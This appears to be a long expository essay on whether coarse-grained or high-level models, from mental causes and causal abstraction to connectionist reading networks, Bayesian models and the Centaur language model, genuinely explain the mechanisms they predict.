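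This is a reasonable preference, but an experimenter with an electrode in A has an equally good reason to treat the loss of one neuron's signal as the smallest change. The circuit alone determines the output in each of the eight cases, but not which cases are nearest, so whether M is the *only* cause depends partly on the purposes of whoever is asking.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, point out that Woodward's own theory avoids this problem, because it requires only that some intervention on the cause would change the effect. If a trainer replaced the scarlet patch with a blue one, the pigeon would stop pecking, so the patch's being scarlet and its being red are both causes. For the same reason, both M and the firing of A and B cause the output to fire, and Kim's mistake is to assume that they compete. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think proportionality is a requirement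 on good explanations, not on causes. That seems the better view, since a description can be more detailed than we need without being false.

Even as a claim about explanation, proportionality is open to dispute. With the full table of the three neurons, we can answer eight questions about what would happen if the neurons were in a different state, whereas with M we can answer only two. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, considers this reason for thinking that interventionism favours the more detailed explanation. A defender of M can reply that the eight answers are repetitive, and that the rule "at least two" states what they have in common. But proportionality isn't enough to make an explanation good, because the property of being in whatever state makes the output fire meets both of List and Menzies's conditions and explains nothing.

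### Changing the mind while holding the brain fixed

Many philosophers hoped that interventionism would rescue mental causes, but Baumgartner argues that Woodward's original definition rules them out. Let P₂ again be the physical base of the woman's decision. His argument then runs as follows:

1. If the decision causes her arm to rise, there must be a possible intervention on the decision that is independent of every other cause of the movement, except causes on the path from the decision to the arm.
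2. P₂ causes her arm to rise.
3. P₂ is not on that path, because it realises the decision and neither causes the other.
4. The intervention would therefore have to change her decision without any accompanying change in P₂.
5. Supervenience makes this impossible, so the decision doesn't cause her arm to rise.

Unlike Kim's argument, this one doesn't need the premise that effects rarely have two sufficient causes. Baumgartner doesn't accept this argument's conclusion. He thinks that scientists, not armchair philosophers, should find out whether mental states have physical effects, and that one of the argument's premises must therefore be wrong.

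The demand to hold P₂ fixed is suspicious. By the same reasoning, a table's weight never dents a carpet, since nobody can change the weight while keeping the mass of every part the same. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that an experimenter testing whether X causes Y should hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not the physical base of X. Woodward agrees in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed.

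One repair is to add an exemption to the definition, so that an intervention on a mental state may also change its physical base. Baumgartner objects that experiments could then never establish a mental cause. Suppose someone changes the woman's mind, her neurons change accordingly, and her arm stays down. Every permitted intervention would have the same result whether the decision and P₂ both cause the arm to rise or P₂ alone does. Yet Woodward summed up his theory with the slogan that there is no causal difference without a difference in what we can manipulate.

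Baumgartner also considers a more modest repair, which limits the definition to cases where the required interventions are possible. The theory then no longer counts against mental causes, but it doesn't support them either, because it doesn't apply to them.

His objection to the exemption has little force for M. Once we know that M consists in at least two neurons firing, there is no further fact about whether M causes part of the effect or the neurons cause all of it. The objection is more serious for pain. As long as nobody can explain why C-fibre firing should hurt, we can't rule out that the firing causes the wince and the pain merely accompanies it. An experiment that changes both together won't show whether the pain helps cause the wince.

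### Letting the mental vary

Woodward proposed another restriction in 2015. A set of variables is suitable for testing causal claims only if interventions could bring about every combination of their values. A model may then contain M or the individual neurons, but not both, so nobody has to hold the neurons fixed while changing M.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, argue that the problem comes back even so. If a mental variable causes some effect in an acceptable model, replacing that variable with its physical base gives another acceptable model, in which the base causes the same effect. But anything that changes the mental variable also changes the base, so it reaches the effect by a second route and isn't a proper intervention on the mental variable. This version of the problem doesn't assume causal closure, so it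 also threatens dualists who think that the mental supervenes on the physical.

They propose to weaken supervenience instead. Suppose a mental variable has two values, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and its physical base has four, with these probabilities:

| Physical state | Probability of *m*₁ | Probability of *m*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | 75% | 25% |
| *p*₂ | 50% | 50% |
| *p*₃ | 25% | 75% |
| *p*₄ | 0% | 100% |

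The physical state still limits the mental one, since *p*₄ rules out *m*₁. But a person in *p*₂ could be in either *m*₁ or *m*₂, so one could in principle change her from *m*₁ to *m*₂ while her brain stays in *p*₂. If something else then changes too, the change in her mental state caused it. Gebharter and Sekatskaya compare this looser link between physical and mental states with a change in how philosophers understand causation. Philosophers once assumed that causes guarantee their effects, but many now accept causes that only make their effects more likely.

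They acknowledge that if changing the woman's decision could move her arm while her brain stayed the same, the decision would contribute something that its physical base didn't, and causal closure would fail. They suggest that a physicalist could keep closure by letting mental states cause only other mental states. Her wish could then cause her decision, but her decision couldn't raise her arm, which is the kind of effect most people wanted to preserve.

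It is also hard to imagine what could carry out such an intervention, since drugs, electrodes and conversations all change the brain, though interventionists don't require that anyone be able to perform it. The proposal doesn't help with M, because the neurons determine M with probability 1. M is as good a candidate for a cause of the output as any coarse variable could be, so giving up the demand to hold the neurons fixed seems more sensible than giving up strict supervenience.

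### Causal abstraction

We can ask whether a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one, instead of asking whether the coarse cause competes with the detailed one. A causal model consists of variables and equations. In an example from Kroedel's *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* (2019), lightning sets a house on fire and a sprinkler system saves it. Let *L* be 1 if lightning strikes, *S* be 1 if the sprinklers come on, and *B* be 1 if the house burns down, with each being 0 otherwise. Lightning sets off the sprinklers, so *S* = *L*. The house burns down exactly when lightning strikes and the sprinklers stay off, so *B* = *L*(1 − *S*). To work out what would have happened without the sprinklers, we replace the equation for *S* with *S* = 0 and leave everything else alone. Since *L* is 1, *B* is now 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the house burns down.

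Causal abstraction is a relation between two such models in which interventions on the simpler one match interventions on the detailed one. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published a formal definition of this kind in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern refined it in 2019. The main requirement is that two procedures agree:

- intervene on the detailed model, let it run, and then coarse-grain the result;
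- coarse-grain the intervention, apply it to the simpler model, and let that run.

For the three neurons, the detailed model has the equation "the output is 1 if *A* + *B* + *C* ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise". The simpler model has "the output equals *M*". Suppose we set A to fire and B and C to be silent. In the detailed model, the sum is 1 and the output is silent. Coarse-grained, the same intervention sets M to absent, and the simpler model also makes the output silent. The two procedures agree in the other seven cases too, so the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. (Setting A alone doesn't settle whether M is present, so it has no counterpart in the simpler model and the requirement doesn't apply to it.)

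In the rewired circuit, the output fires if we make M present by setting A and B to fire, but not if we do it by setting B and C to fire. No equation that links M to the output can be right in both cases, even though M still supervenes on the three neurons. So supervenience doesn't guarantee that a coarse variable is useful for describing causes.

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed a real example, total cholesterol, in 2004. If we ignore some smaller components, total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol (HDL), which doctors long believed protects against it. One patient might have 150 milligrams of LDL and 50 of HDL per decilitre of blood, and another might have 100 of each. Both have a total of 200, but the first has a higher risk, other things being equal. We can't say what would happen if we raised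 either patient's total to 240 without knowing which kind we would add.

Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so HDL may not protect anyone. The example works even if only LDL matters, because two patients with the same total cholesterol can have different amounts of LDL. Total cholesterol might still predict heart disease quite well in a large population, since people with high totals usually have a lot of LDL.

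This test doesn't require us to decide which alternatives are nearest, because it covers every intervention that has a counterpart. It also doesn't require anyone to change M while holding the neurons fixed. But it can't tell us whether M is a better description than the neurons, since the detailed model is accurate as well. (Computer scientists use the same test on trained neural networks, to check claims about what those networks compute.)

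### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to show that a coarse description of a system can score higher than a detailed one on a measure called effective information. He introduced the idea in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. To calculate the measure for a system that moves from state to state, an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the average amount of information, in bits, that the chosen state provides about the next one.

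Consider a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, perhaps the same one again. From the eighth, it always stays put. If the experimenter sets each state equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next overall. When she chooses the eighth state, she narrows eight possibilities to one, which is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When she chooses one of the other seven, she only narrows eight possibilities to seven, which is worth log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.19 bits. The average is:

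(1 × 3 + 7 × 0.19) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

If we group the first seven states together as G, the system has two coarse states, G and the eighth, and it always stays in whichever one it is in. Setting the current coarse state therefore narrows the next one from two possibilities to one, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of effective information. That is almost twice as much as the detailed description has, and Hoel calls this causal emergence.

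The gain comes from removing noise. What the system does next doesn't depend on which of the seven states it is in, so including this detail in a description adds only randomness. The three neurons have no noise to remove. Half of their eight states make the output fire, so setting them at random gives 1 bit of information about the output. Setting M at random also gives 1 bit, so M scores the same as the full table on Hoel's measure.

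Critics have objected that the gain depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state. In the detailed description she chooses the eighth state one time in eight, but in the coarse description she chooses it half the time. If she had kept to one time in eight, the coarse description would also have scored 0.54 bits. The detailed description would also have scored 1 bit if she had chosen the eighth state half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen. So the gain comes from the change in frequencies rather than from the grouping.

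In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), Hoel connected his measure to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. An engineer can send more information through a noisy channel by choosing the right code, and Hoel argued that a coarse description likewise makes better use of a system's causal structure. The comparison makes the grouping seem less arbitrary. But a code can't increase a channel's capacity, and the eight-state system can carry 1 bit whether or not anyone groups its states. The example is therefore better evidence that the coarse description is efficient than that the coarse states have extra causal power.

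Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee also objected in 2022 that Hoel's method can distort the causal facts. It averages over the states in a group even when their effects differ, and it weights them equally although nothing in the system requires this. Suppose we change the example so that a system in the seventh state moves to the eighth a seventh of the time, instead of staying where it is. The detailed description still scores about 0.54 bits and the grouped one about 0.93, so Hoel's measure still favours grouping. In the grouped description, a system in G moves to the eighth state about 2% of the time. But the system actually makes that move about 14% of the time from the seventh state, and never from the other six. An experimenter who sets the system to G will get 2% only if she happens to choose the seven states equally often. G passed the test for causal abstraction in the original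 example, but it now fails, as total cholesterol does.

In 2025, Hoel published a substantial revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0*. It starts from two more basic components of causation, how reliably a cause brings about its effect and how far the effect depends on that particular cause. It also no longer looks for a single best level. Hoel treats the levels of a system as slices of one object and calculates what each adds to the levels below it, so a system's causal workings can be spread across several levels.

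He demonstrates the revised theory on small systems whose states and probabilities he can write down in full. Even these have many levels to compare, since eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Nobody could try every grouping of the states of thirty neurons, so a researcher would need some idea of what the neurons were doing to know which groupings to test.

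## Why did critics say that connectionist and other statistical models hide the mechanism?

Psychologists who train connectionist networks face the same difficulty with systems they built themselves. They can read every weight in a network and switch off any part of it, yet not know which groups of hidden units to look at or what those units do. In the 1990s, several critics argued that such a network explains little or nothing about the mind, however closely its output matches what people do. Some of them were discussing a network that reads English words aloud.

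### A network that reads aloud

English spelling is only partly regular. HAVE, for example, doesn't rhyme with GAVE, SAVE or CAVE. Many psychologists in the 1980s accepted a theory that skilled readers cope with this by using two routes from print to speech. They look up familiar words in a mental dictionary, which is how they can pronounce YACHT. They also have rules for turning letters into sounds, which is how they can pronounce a made-up word such as SLINT. Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the theory, claimed that no single procedure could do both jobs.

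In *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) described a network with no dictionary or rules. It had 400 input units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 output units for sound. With one input unit per letter, BAT and TAB would have produced the same input, so they coded words as overlapping groups of three characters. MAKE became \_MA, MAK, AKE and KE\_, with the underscore marking the edge of the word.

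Each input unit had a random list of ten first letters, ten middle letters and ten last letters. It came on if the word contained any of the 1,000 triples (10 × 10 × 10) that those lists allow, so no unit stood for a single letter or triple. A given triple turned on about 20 units, and only the combination identified it. The output units coded sounds in a similar way. For example, one came on for any word containing a vowel, then a sound like "s" or "f", then a sound like "t", so it came on for both POST and SOFT.

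If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 400 × 200 + 200 × 460 = 172,000 weights between spelling and sound. More connections ran back from the hidden units to the spelling units, and the researchers used these to model how people judge whether a string of letters is a word. The weights started at random values between −0.5 and 0.5.

The training list had 2,897 entries, nearly all of them different one-syllable words. In each of 250 rounds, a computer drew words at random from the list, favouring common ones. THE had a 93% chance of being drawn in a round, and the rarest words had about a 6% chance. After each word, backpropagation adjusted the weights to bring the output closer to the correct pronunciation. Training took about 150,000 word presentations. The researchers narrowed the frequency gap between common and rare words because training with realistic frequencies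 would have taken several months on their computers.

They then compared the network's output for each word with the correct pronunciation and with every alternative that differed from it by one sound. An incorrect pronunciation was the closest match in only 77 cases, or 2.7%. In 14 of those, the researchers had miscoded the word in the training list. For instance, they had entered JAYS with a final "s" sound, but the network's output was closer to the correct "z", as in DAYS. Some of the real errors, such as pronouncing PLAID as "played", were ones that children make when they apply a regular pronunciation to an irregular word.

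The more interesting results concern speed. In an experiment that Seidenberg had published in 1985, students took the following times to start saying a printed word:

| Type of word | Example | Average time (milliseconds) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, regular | NINE | 540 | 0.4% |
| Common, irregular | LOSE | 541 | 0.9% |
| Rare, regular | MODE | 556 | 2.3% |
| Rare, irregular | DEAF | 583 | 5.1% |

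An irregular spelling slowed the students down only when the word was rare. The network had no reaction times, because the program computed each output in a single pass. Seidenberg and McClelland therefore used an error score, the sum of the squared differences between each sound unit's actual and correct activation. They assumed that a clearer pattern would let a speaker start sooner, and found that people's naming times were usually about ten times the error score plus 500 to 600 milliseconds. In an experiment by Roman Taraban and McClelland, people took 32 milliseconds longer to name rare irregular words than rare regular ones. The network's error scores for the same words differed by about 2.5, which corresponds to 25 milliseconds. Across 14 such comparisons from eight experiments, the effects in people and in the network correlated at 0.915.

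Seidenberg and McClelland also proposed a reason for the pattern. Each presentation of a word shifts the weights in a direction that reduces the error for that word. A common word gets many such shifts. A rare regular word like MODE gets few of its own, but training on CODE and RODE makes many of the same changes. DEAF also gets few, and training on LEAF helps little. Irregularity matters less for HAVE because the word comes up so often that its error score is already near the lowest it can reach.

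In 1990, Derek Besner and colleagues pointed out that the network was much worse than people at pronouncing made-up words. Later networks that coded spelling and sound differently largely overcame this weakness. Bullinaria, for example, based a new class of networks on NETtalk, the 1987 network that learned to read text aloud. The best of them correctly read all of Seidenberg and McClelland's training list and more than 95% of a standard set of made-up words.

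### Reproducing the data without a theory

Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that we shouldn't regard connectionist networks as theories of cognition. The reading network illustrates why, because you can't tell how it reads by looking at its 172,000 weights. If a colleague gave you a sealed box that read words aloud with the same delays and mistakes as a person, you wouldn't have a theory of reading until someone could explain how the box worked.

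McCloskey also denied that such networks are simulations of theories. A programmer who believes in the two-route theory can write a program that looks up some words and applies rules to others, then see whether it behaves like a person. Seidenberg and McClelland had no such theory of what each hidden unit would do and left that to training. Their general claims, such as that a single procedure handles every kind of word, don't explain why the network pronounced GEM correctly but gave GIN a hard "g".

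Coltheart made the complaint more precise in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology* by distinguishing two kinds of architecture. The designers of a network know its network architecture (how many units it has and which ones connect) but not its functional architecture (how the trained network divides up the task). Some hidden units could end up acting as entries for individual irregular words while the rest handle regular spellings. The network would then have two routes after all, although nobody had designed it that way.

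The three-neuron example shows why we can't identify a mechanism from its output alone. The output neuron could count how many of A, B and C are firing. Or the circuit could check each pair, using three hidden units: one that fires when A and B both fire, one for A and C, and one for B and C. The output neuron would then fire if any hidden unit does. Both circuits give the right output in all eight cases.

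In 1993, David Plaut and McClelland looked for two routes inside a newer reading network with 100 hidden units. They found no evidence that it reserved any of these units for irregular words. Coltheart replied that the training list contained about 700 irregular words, so the network couldn't have set aside a unit for each. The number 100 was arbitrary, and training might have produced a different division of labour with more hidden units. He also pointed out that training starts from random weights. If there are several ways to read aloud, the one the network learns may depend on those weights, and it may not be the one people use.

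Coltheart concluded that psychologists should first work out a functional architecture from experiments on people and then build a network by hand to match it. This guarantees that they know how their model works, but they lose the chance that training will find a solution no psychologist had thought of, which is a major reason to train networks.

### Unit 123

Green developed the best-known version of the complaint in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998). He compared connectionist networks with Mendel's theory of heredity. Mendel couldn't see genes, but each gene in his theory was responsible for a particular trait. On this theory, a pea plant is short only if it inherits two "short" versions of the gene for height. If we cross two plants that each have one "tall" and one "short" version, a quarter of the offspring should be short, and roughly a quarter are. If we removed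 this gene from the theory, we would lose the prediction about height, but not the one about the colour of the peas.

The parts of older computer models of the mind also have functions. For example, one model of grammar contains a rule for attaching nouns to noun phrases. A linguist can explain that the rule is there because the model would produce ungrammatical sentences without it. Green then imagines asking why a network contains unit 123. The answer is probably that there is no particular reason and that the network would work just as well without it.

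Green argues that if a network with 326 units predicts people's behaviour correctly, nobody would say this confirms that the mind has 326 units of some kind, because a network with 325 or 350 might have done equally well. The modeller can instead claim that the mind uses some network of roughly this sort. But that claim is hard to refute, and Green agrees with Karl Popper that scientists should make claims bold enough for a test to prove them wrong.

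The pairs circuit meets Green's standard because each of its hidden units has a specific function. For example, removing the unit for A and B causes an error in only one of the eight cases, when A and B fire and C doesn't. In a network with hundreds of hidden units, training rarely produces units with such specific functions.

Green illustrates the problem with a historian who feeds a network data on the economy, public morale and popular political ideas before many past uprisings, and trains it to output what happened next, such as a revolution or a failed revolt. The historian places 72 hidden units between input and output, and calls them "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation of the time". The network gets the outcomes right, but the historian still can't say what causes revolutions, and he hasn't shown that the 72 units correspond to 72 real things.

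Green suspects that networks succeed partly because they have so many adjustable numbers, or weights. The reading network had about 59 weights between spelling and sound for every entry in its training list, so it's not very surprising that it learned the list. But Seidenberg and McClelland trained it only on pronunciations, never on reaction times, so its match with people's reaction times can't have come from adjusting the weights to fit them.

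Green is also too quick to treat the number of units as unimportant. One unit more or less may not matter, but when Seidenberg and McClelland trained a network with far fewer hidden units, its output resembled that of many dyslexic readers.

### What the units stand for

Connectionists could answer Green that the units are neurons. Unit 123 would then correspond to something in the brain, even if it had no function that a psychologist could name. But Francis Crick and Chiho Asanuma had listed several ways units differ from neurons. The most important is that a typical unit excites some of the units it connects to and inhibits others, which few neurons in mammals do. Green thought that connectionists who gave this answer would have to restrict their networks to what real neurons can do.

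*Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001) considers the reply that a unit in a connectionist network represents a small group of neurons, which together could do what no single neuron can. The paper responds that defenders of rules and symbols can make the same argument. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that a few idealised neurons can compute logical functions such as "and" and "or", so a group of neurons could just as well correspond to a symbol.

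McCloskey had suggested using networks the way medical researchers use laboratory animals. Researchers can damage or retrain a network in ways that would be unethical with a person, and they know its structure exactly. Green objects that researchers can generalise from rats to people because the two species share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, and that there is no comparable reason to generalise from a network. He adds that running a network is only a long calculation, so its result was fixed in advance even if nobody knew it.

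The point about rats is good, although the network's human-like delays and mistakes give some reason to think that it resembles a reader. The point about mathematics is weaker, because a weather forecast is also a long calculation, and we can learn about tomorrow's weather from it if the equations describe the air well enough. Green is really asking what the reading network's equations describe.

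### A different charge

Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism on other grounds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They attribute this to thoughts having parts, much as sentences do, which the mind can rearrange. Connectionist units are connected but have no grammar, so nothing in a network's design would prevent it from learning to handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that the brain might be a connectionist network at the level of neurons, but they think this network would only be the hardware on which a mind made of symbols runs.

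Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about the structure of thought. They could know the role of every unit in a network and still object that it lacked the right structure. Green's complaint, by contrast, would apply to a network that handled every sentence perfectly if nobody knew how it did so. He says his argument doesn't assume that thinking consists of manipulating symbols.

The idea that networks are only hardware also conflicts with Fodor and Pylyshyn's wish to let psychologists ignore hardware. After brain damage, people become gradually worse at tasks instead of losing the ability altogether. Damaged networks also become gradually worse, whereas many symbolic programs crash. If the explanation is that the mind's symbols run on a network, psychologists need to know about the network. Chater and Oaksford argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn repeatedly commit themselves to this conclusion when they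 try to account for such attractive features of networks.

### Who does the explaining

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green had looked for the theory in the wrong place. Scientists propose theories, and a network is one of the tools they use to work them out. They eventually publish an article that describes which properties of the network matter and why, rather than a list of units and weights.

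His best example is research by Plaut and Tim Shallice on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. A patient may misread "cat" as a word that looks similar, such as "cot", or as one with a related meaning, such as "dog". It seems odd that the same injury should cause both errors. An earlier network by Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice had made both kinds of error after they damaged it. Plaut and Shallice then varied the number of units, the layout of the connections and the training procedure, and the pattern of errors hardly changed.

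Their networks all had attractors, which are patterns of activity that a network settles into from any similar starting pattern, just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Each familiar meaning had its own attractor, and related meanings had attractors close together. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they start the network off in similar patterns, but an intact network still reaches the right meaning for each. Damage changes which starting patterns lead to which attractor, as if the bowls had changed shape, so the word "cat" may now lead to the nearby attractor for "dog", or to the one for "cot".

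This largely answers Green's point about 326 units. The details of a network are optional, but researchers can vary them to find out which properties the result depends on. Physicists do much the same with a gas. No single helium atom has its own role in explaining the pressure on the walls of a box, and the gas would behave the same with one atom fewer. Green anticipated a comparison with atoms and replied that we know what atoms are and where to look for them. That is true, but it is a different requirement from his original one, that each theoretical entity should have its own role.

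Mark Seidenberg had made a similar reply in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). He accepted that a psychologist can use a network just as a statistical tool for analysing complicated data. But he thought that theories built on connectionism's few general principles, which apply to many tasks, could explain behaviour as well as describe it. In passages that Goldsmith quotes, Seidenberg contrasts descriptive theories, which researchers fit to the results of particular experiments, with explanatory ones, whose concepts have support from elsewhere. For example, his explanation of why irregular spelling slows people down only on rare words depends on how training adjusts shared weights, which researchers had studied for reasons unrelated to reading.

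Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, tried to say what the units stand for. He placed connectionist models at a level between neurons and the concepts people consciously use. In an example he used elsewhere, the idea of a cup of coffee corresponds to activity in many units for finer features, such as a hot liquid or a burnt smell. Familiar concepts and rules then describe the network approximately, much as Newton's laws describe large collections of particles. Smolensky admitted that such networks were hard to analyse for the high-level properties that psychologists care about.

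Green argues that nobody has explained what exists at this middle level, if it contains neither concepts nor neurons. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the idea of such a level isn't new, since traditional theories of speech and vision also break things down into fine features. The middle level is especially hard to find in the reading network, because the researchers chose the spelling units' letters at random for convenience, so no one would expect to find those particular units in a reader's head.

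### Looking inside NETtalk

Hidden units can sometimes be interpreted. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units, to take in seven letters at a time and produce the sound of the middle one. They then listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". For each pairing, they calculated the average activation of every hidden unit, then grouped the pairings that produced similar patterns.

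The largest division was between vowels and consonants, although neither the input nor the training procedure had labelled them. Within the vowels, pairings that shared a letter tended to group together, while the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained networks from different random starting weights, the final weights differed completely, but the groupings were much the same. Coltheart was therefore right that training can produce different weights, but in this case the differences had little effect on how the networks organised the task.

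This shows that researchers can find order in a trained network without assigning a function to every unit. But the grouping shows only which patterns resemble each other, not how the network turns an "e" into the right sound in a particular word. And as with decoding from brain scans, a distinction that a researcher finds may not affect the output units. To find out, she would have to change those patterns and see whether the pronunciation changed.

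Parts of Green's argument survive all these replies. A network's success doesn't confirm its details, and it confirms a general principle only if someone has shown that the success depends on that principle, as Plaut and Shallice did for attractors. Coltheart had said that no single procedure could accurately pronounce both irregular words and made-up ones. The 1989 network didn't refute him, because it was poor at made-up words. Later networks such as Bullinaria's do well at both, but that doesn't show that people use a single procedure. Coltheart and colleagues also turned the two-route theory into a working program, so the dispute has to be settled by experiments for which the two models predict different results. Connectionists who claim that their networks work the way people do, and don't just behave alike, still need to explain what in a person the units correspond to.

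### Chomsky and Norvig

Critics make the same complaint about other statistical models. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised statistical research on language for judging a model successful if it approximates unanalysed data, a standard he said was new in science. In an interview the following year, he imagined abolishing the physics department and feeding a computer endless videos of what happens outside the window. The computer might predict what happens next better than any physicist, since physicists can't predict where a particular leaf will blow. But physicists learned how things move by designing experiments that remove complications such as friction, which affects almost everything that moves outside the window.

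Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011) that respectable theories also contain numbers fitted to data. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* as *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², and physicists have to estimate *G* from noisy measurements.

Norvig also thought that probabilities often describe language better than rules do. One of his examples is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". In a very large sample of English text, he found that "ie" is more common than "ei" even after "c", as in "science", "society" and "ancient".

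Chomsky and Norvig also disagreed about a pair of sentences. In 1957, Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. Neither had ever occurred in English, as far as anyone knew, so he argued that a statistical model would have to treat them as equally unlikely. Norvig cited a model that Fernando Pereira trained on newspaper text in 2000. It grouped words into classes by which words tend to follow which, and it gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

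Chomsky was wrong about what statistical models could do, at least for this sentence. His objection about explanation is harder to dismiss. Newton's law has one fitted number, and a physicist can say exactly what it does. Norvig conceded that nobody can understand a model with billions of fitted numbers by inspecting them one at a time. He thought people could still learn by studying where the model succeeds and fails and how it improves with more data. This is close to Goldsmith's reply to Green and has the same limit, because someone has to do that analysis before the model explains anything.

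### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig took his title from Leo Breiman, a statistician and longtime consultant. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Breiman described nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into an outcome, such as whether she survives. Data modellers assume that the box contains a fairly simple process, such as a weighted sum plus random noise. They estimate the weights and draw conclusions about nature from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the contents of the box as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and thought this had harmed the field.

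He argued that simple, readable models can hide the mechanism too. Suppose a statistician has 30 measurements and wants the five that best predict an outcome. There are 142,506 ways to choose five from 30, and many of the resulting equations may fit the data almost equally well. One equation might make blood pressure look important while another leaves it out. A statistician who publishes only the best-fitting equation gives readers a clear account of what matters, but a slightly different sample might have produced a different account.

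Breiman used data from 155 hepatitis patients to compare two methods of predicting death. Logistic regression, a standard data model, was wrong for 17.4% of the patients. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong for only 12.3%. Nobody can follow a whole forest of trees, but Breiman could find out which measurements it relied on by scrambling them one at a time and seeing how much worse the predictions became. This didn't show what kept the patients alive, since a measurement can help predict death without causing it.

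The statistician David Cox replied that predictions become more and more tentative under new conditions if nobody understands the process behind the data. Breiman's test on new cases doesn't address this objection, because his new cases came from the same source as the old ones. But a data model whose simple assumptions are false may not do better when conditions change.

### Bayesian models of the mind

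Models can leave out the mechanism even when their equations are easy to read. Bayesian psychologists work out what a rational person would conclude from the available evidence and then check whether real people agree. They use Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a hypothesis *h* given data *d* is:

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a man will live if he has reached a certain age. If half of the men who reach 80 die before 88, the rational guess for a man of 80 is 88. People's typical answers to this and several similar questions were close to the rational ones. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people make nearly optimal use of accurate background knowledge in everyday predictions.

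In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that many Bayesians explain behaviour by showing that it is rational and ignore how the mind produces it. They compared this with behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. They also worried that researchers might be able to make many kinds of behaviour look rational by choosing the hypotheses and their starting probabilities. They wanted Bayesians to combine their models with theories of memory, attention and the brain.

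Nick Chater and colleagues replied in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists* (2011) that nobody held the view Jones and Love were attacking. They said Bayesians mostly ask what problem the mind is solving and why a certain answer is a good one. The vision scientist David Marr had argued that this is a separate question from how a system computes the answer, using a cash register as an example. A shopkeeper wants the same total whatever order she enters the prices in, and addition gives her that. This helps explain why the machine adds, whether it uses gears or a chip. Chater and colleagues also said that many Bayesians do study mechanisms, including ways people might approximate the rational answer by imagining or remembering a few examples.

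The reply is a fair defence of the question, but psychologists can easily mistake an answer to it for a mechanism. In 2008, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadi Homaei showed that people could have made the predictions Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected without any of them knowing how long men usually live. If each person made a crude guess from only two remembered examples, many guesses would be poor, but the group's typical answer would still be close to the rational one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's participants had also disagreed considerably, which fits guesses from a few memories better than accurate, shared knowledge.

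## Does a model that predicts people's choices explain them?

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's formula applied to one kind of guess. Griffiths later joined about forty researchers who wanted to predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents the result, a language model called Centaur. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Centaur predicts people's choices better than almost all the specialised models that psychologists had built, but nobody has worked out how it does so.

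### Training Centaur

The researchers first assembled a dataset, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They rewrote each experiment by hand as English text, with one document for each person's session. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. Each document gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the person pressed and the points she won.

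They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, and left those weights alone. Instead, they added two small grids of new numbers, *L*₁ and *L*₂, to each layer. If *X* is the layer's input and *W* its original weights, the layer used to compute *XW*. It now computes:

*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

*α* sets how much the new part counts. *L*₁ reduces the input to eight numbers and *L*₂ expands them again, which keeps the grids small. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, *W* contains about 67 million numbers, but the two grids together contain only about 131,000. Across the whole model, there were roughly 105 million new numbers, or 0.15% of the number of original weights. Training adjusted them to predict people's responses, not the rest of the text, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

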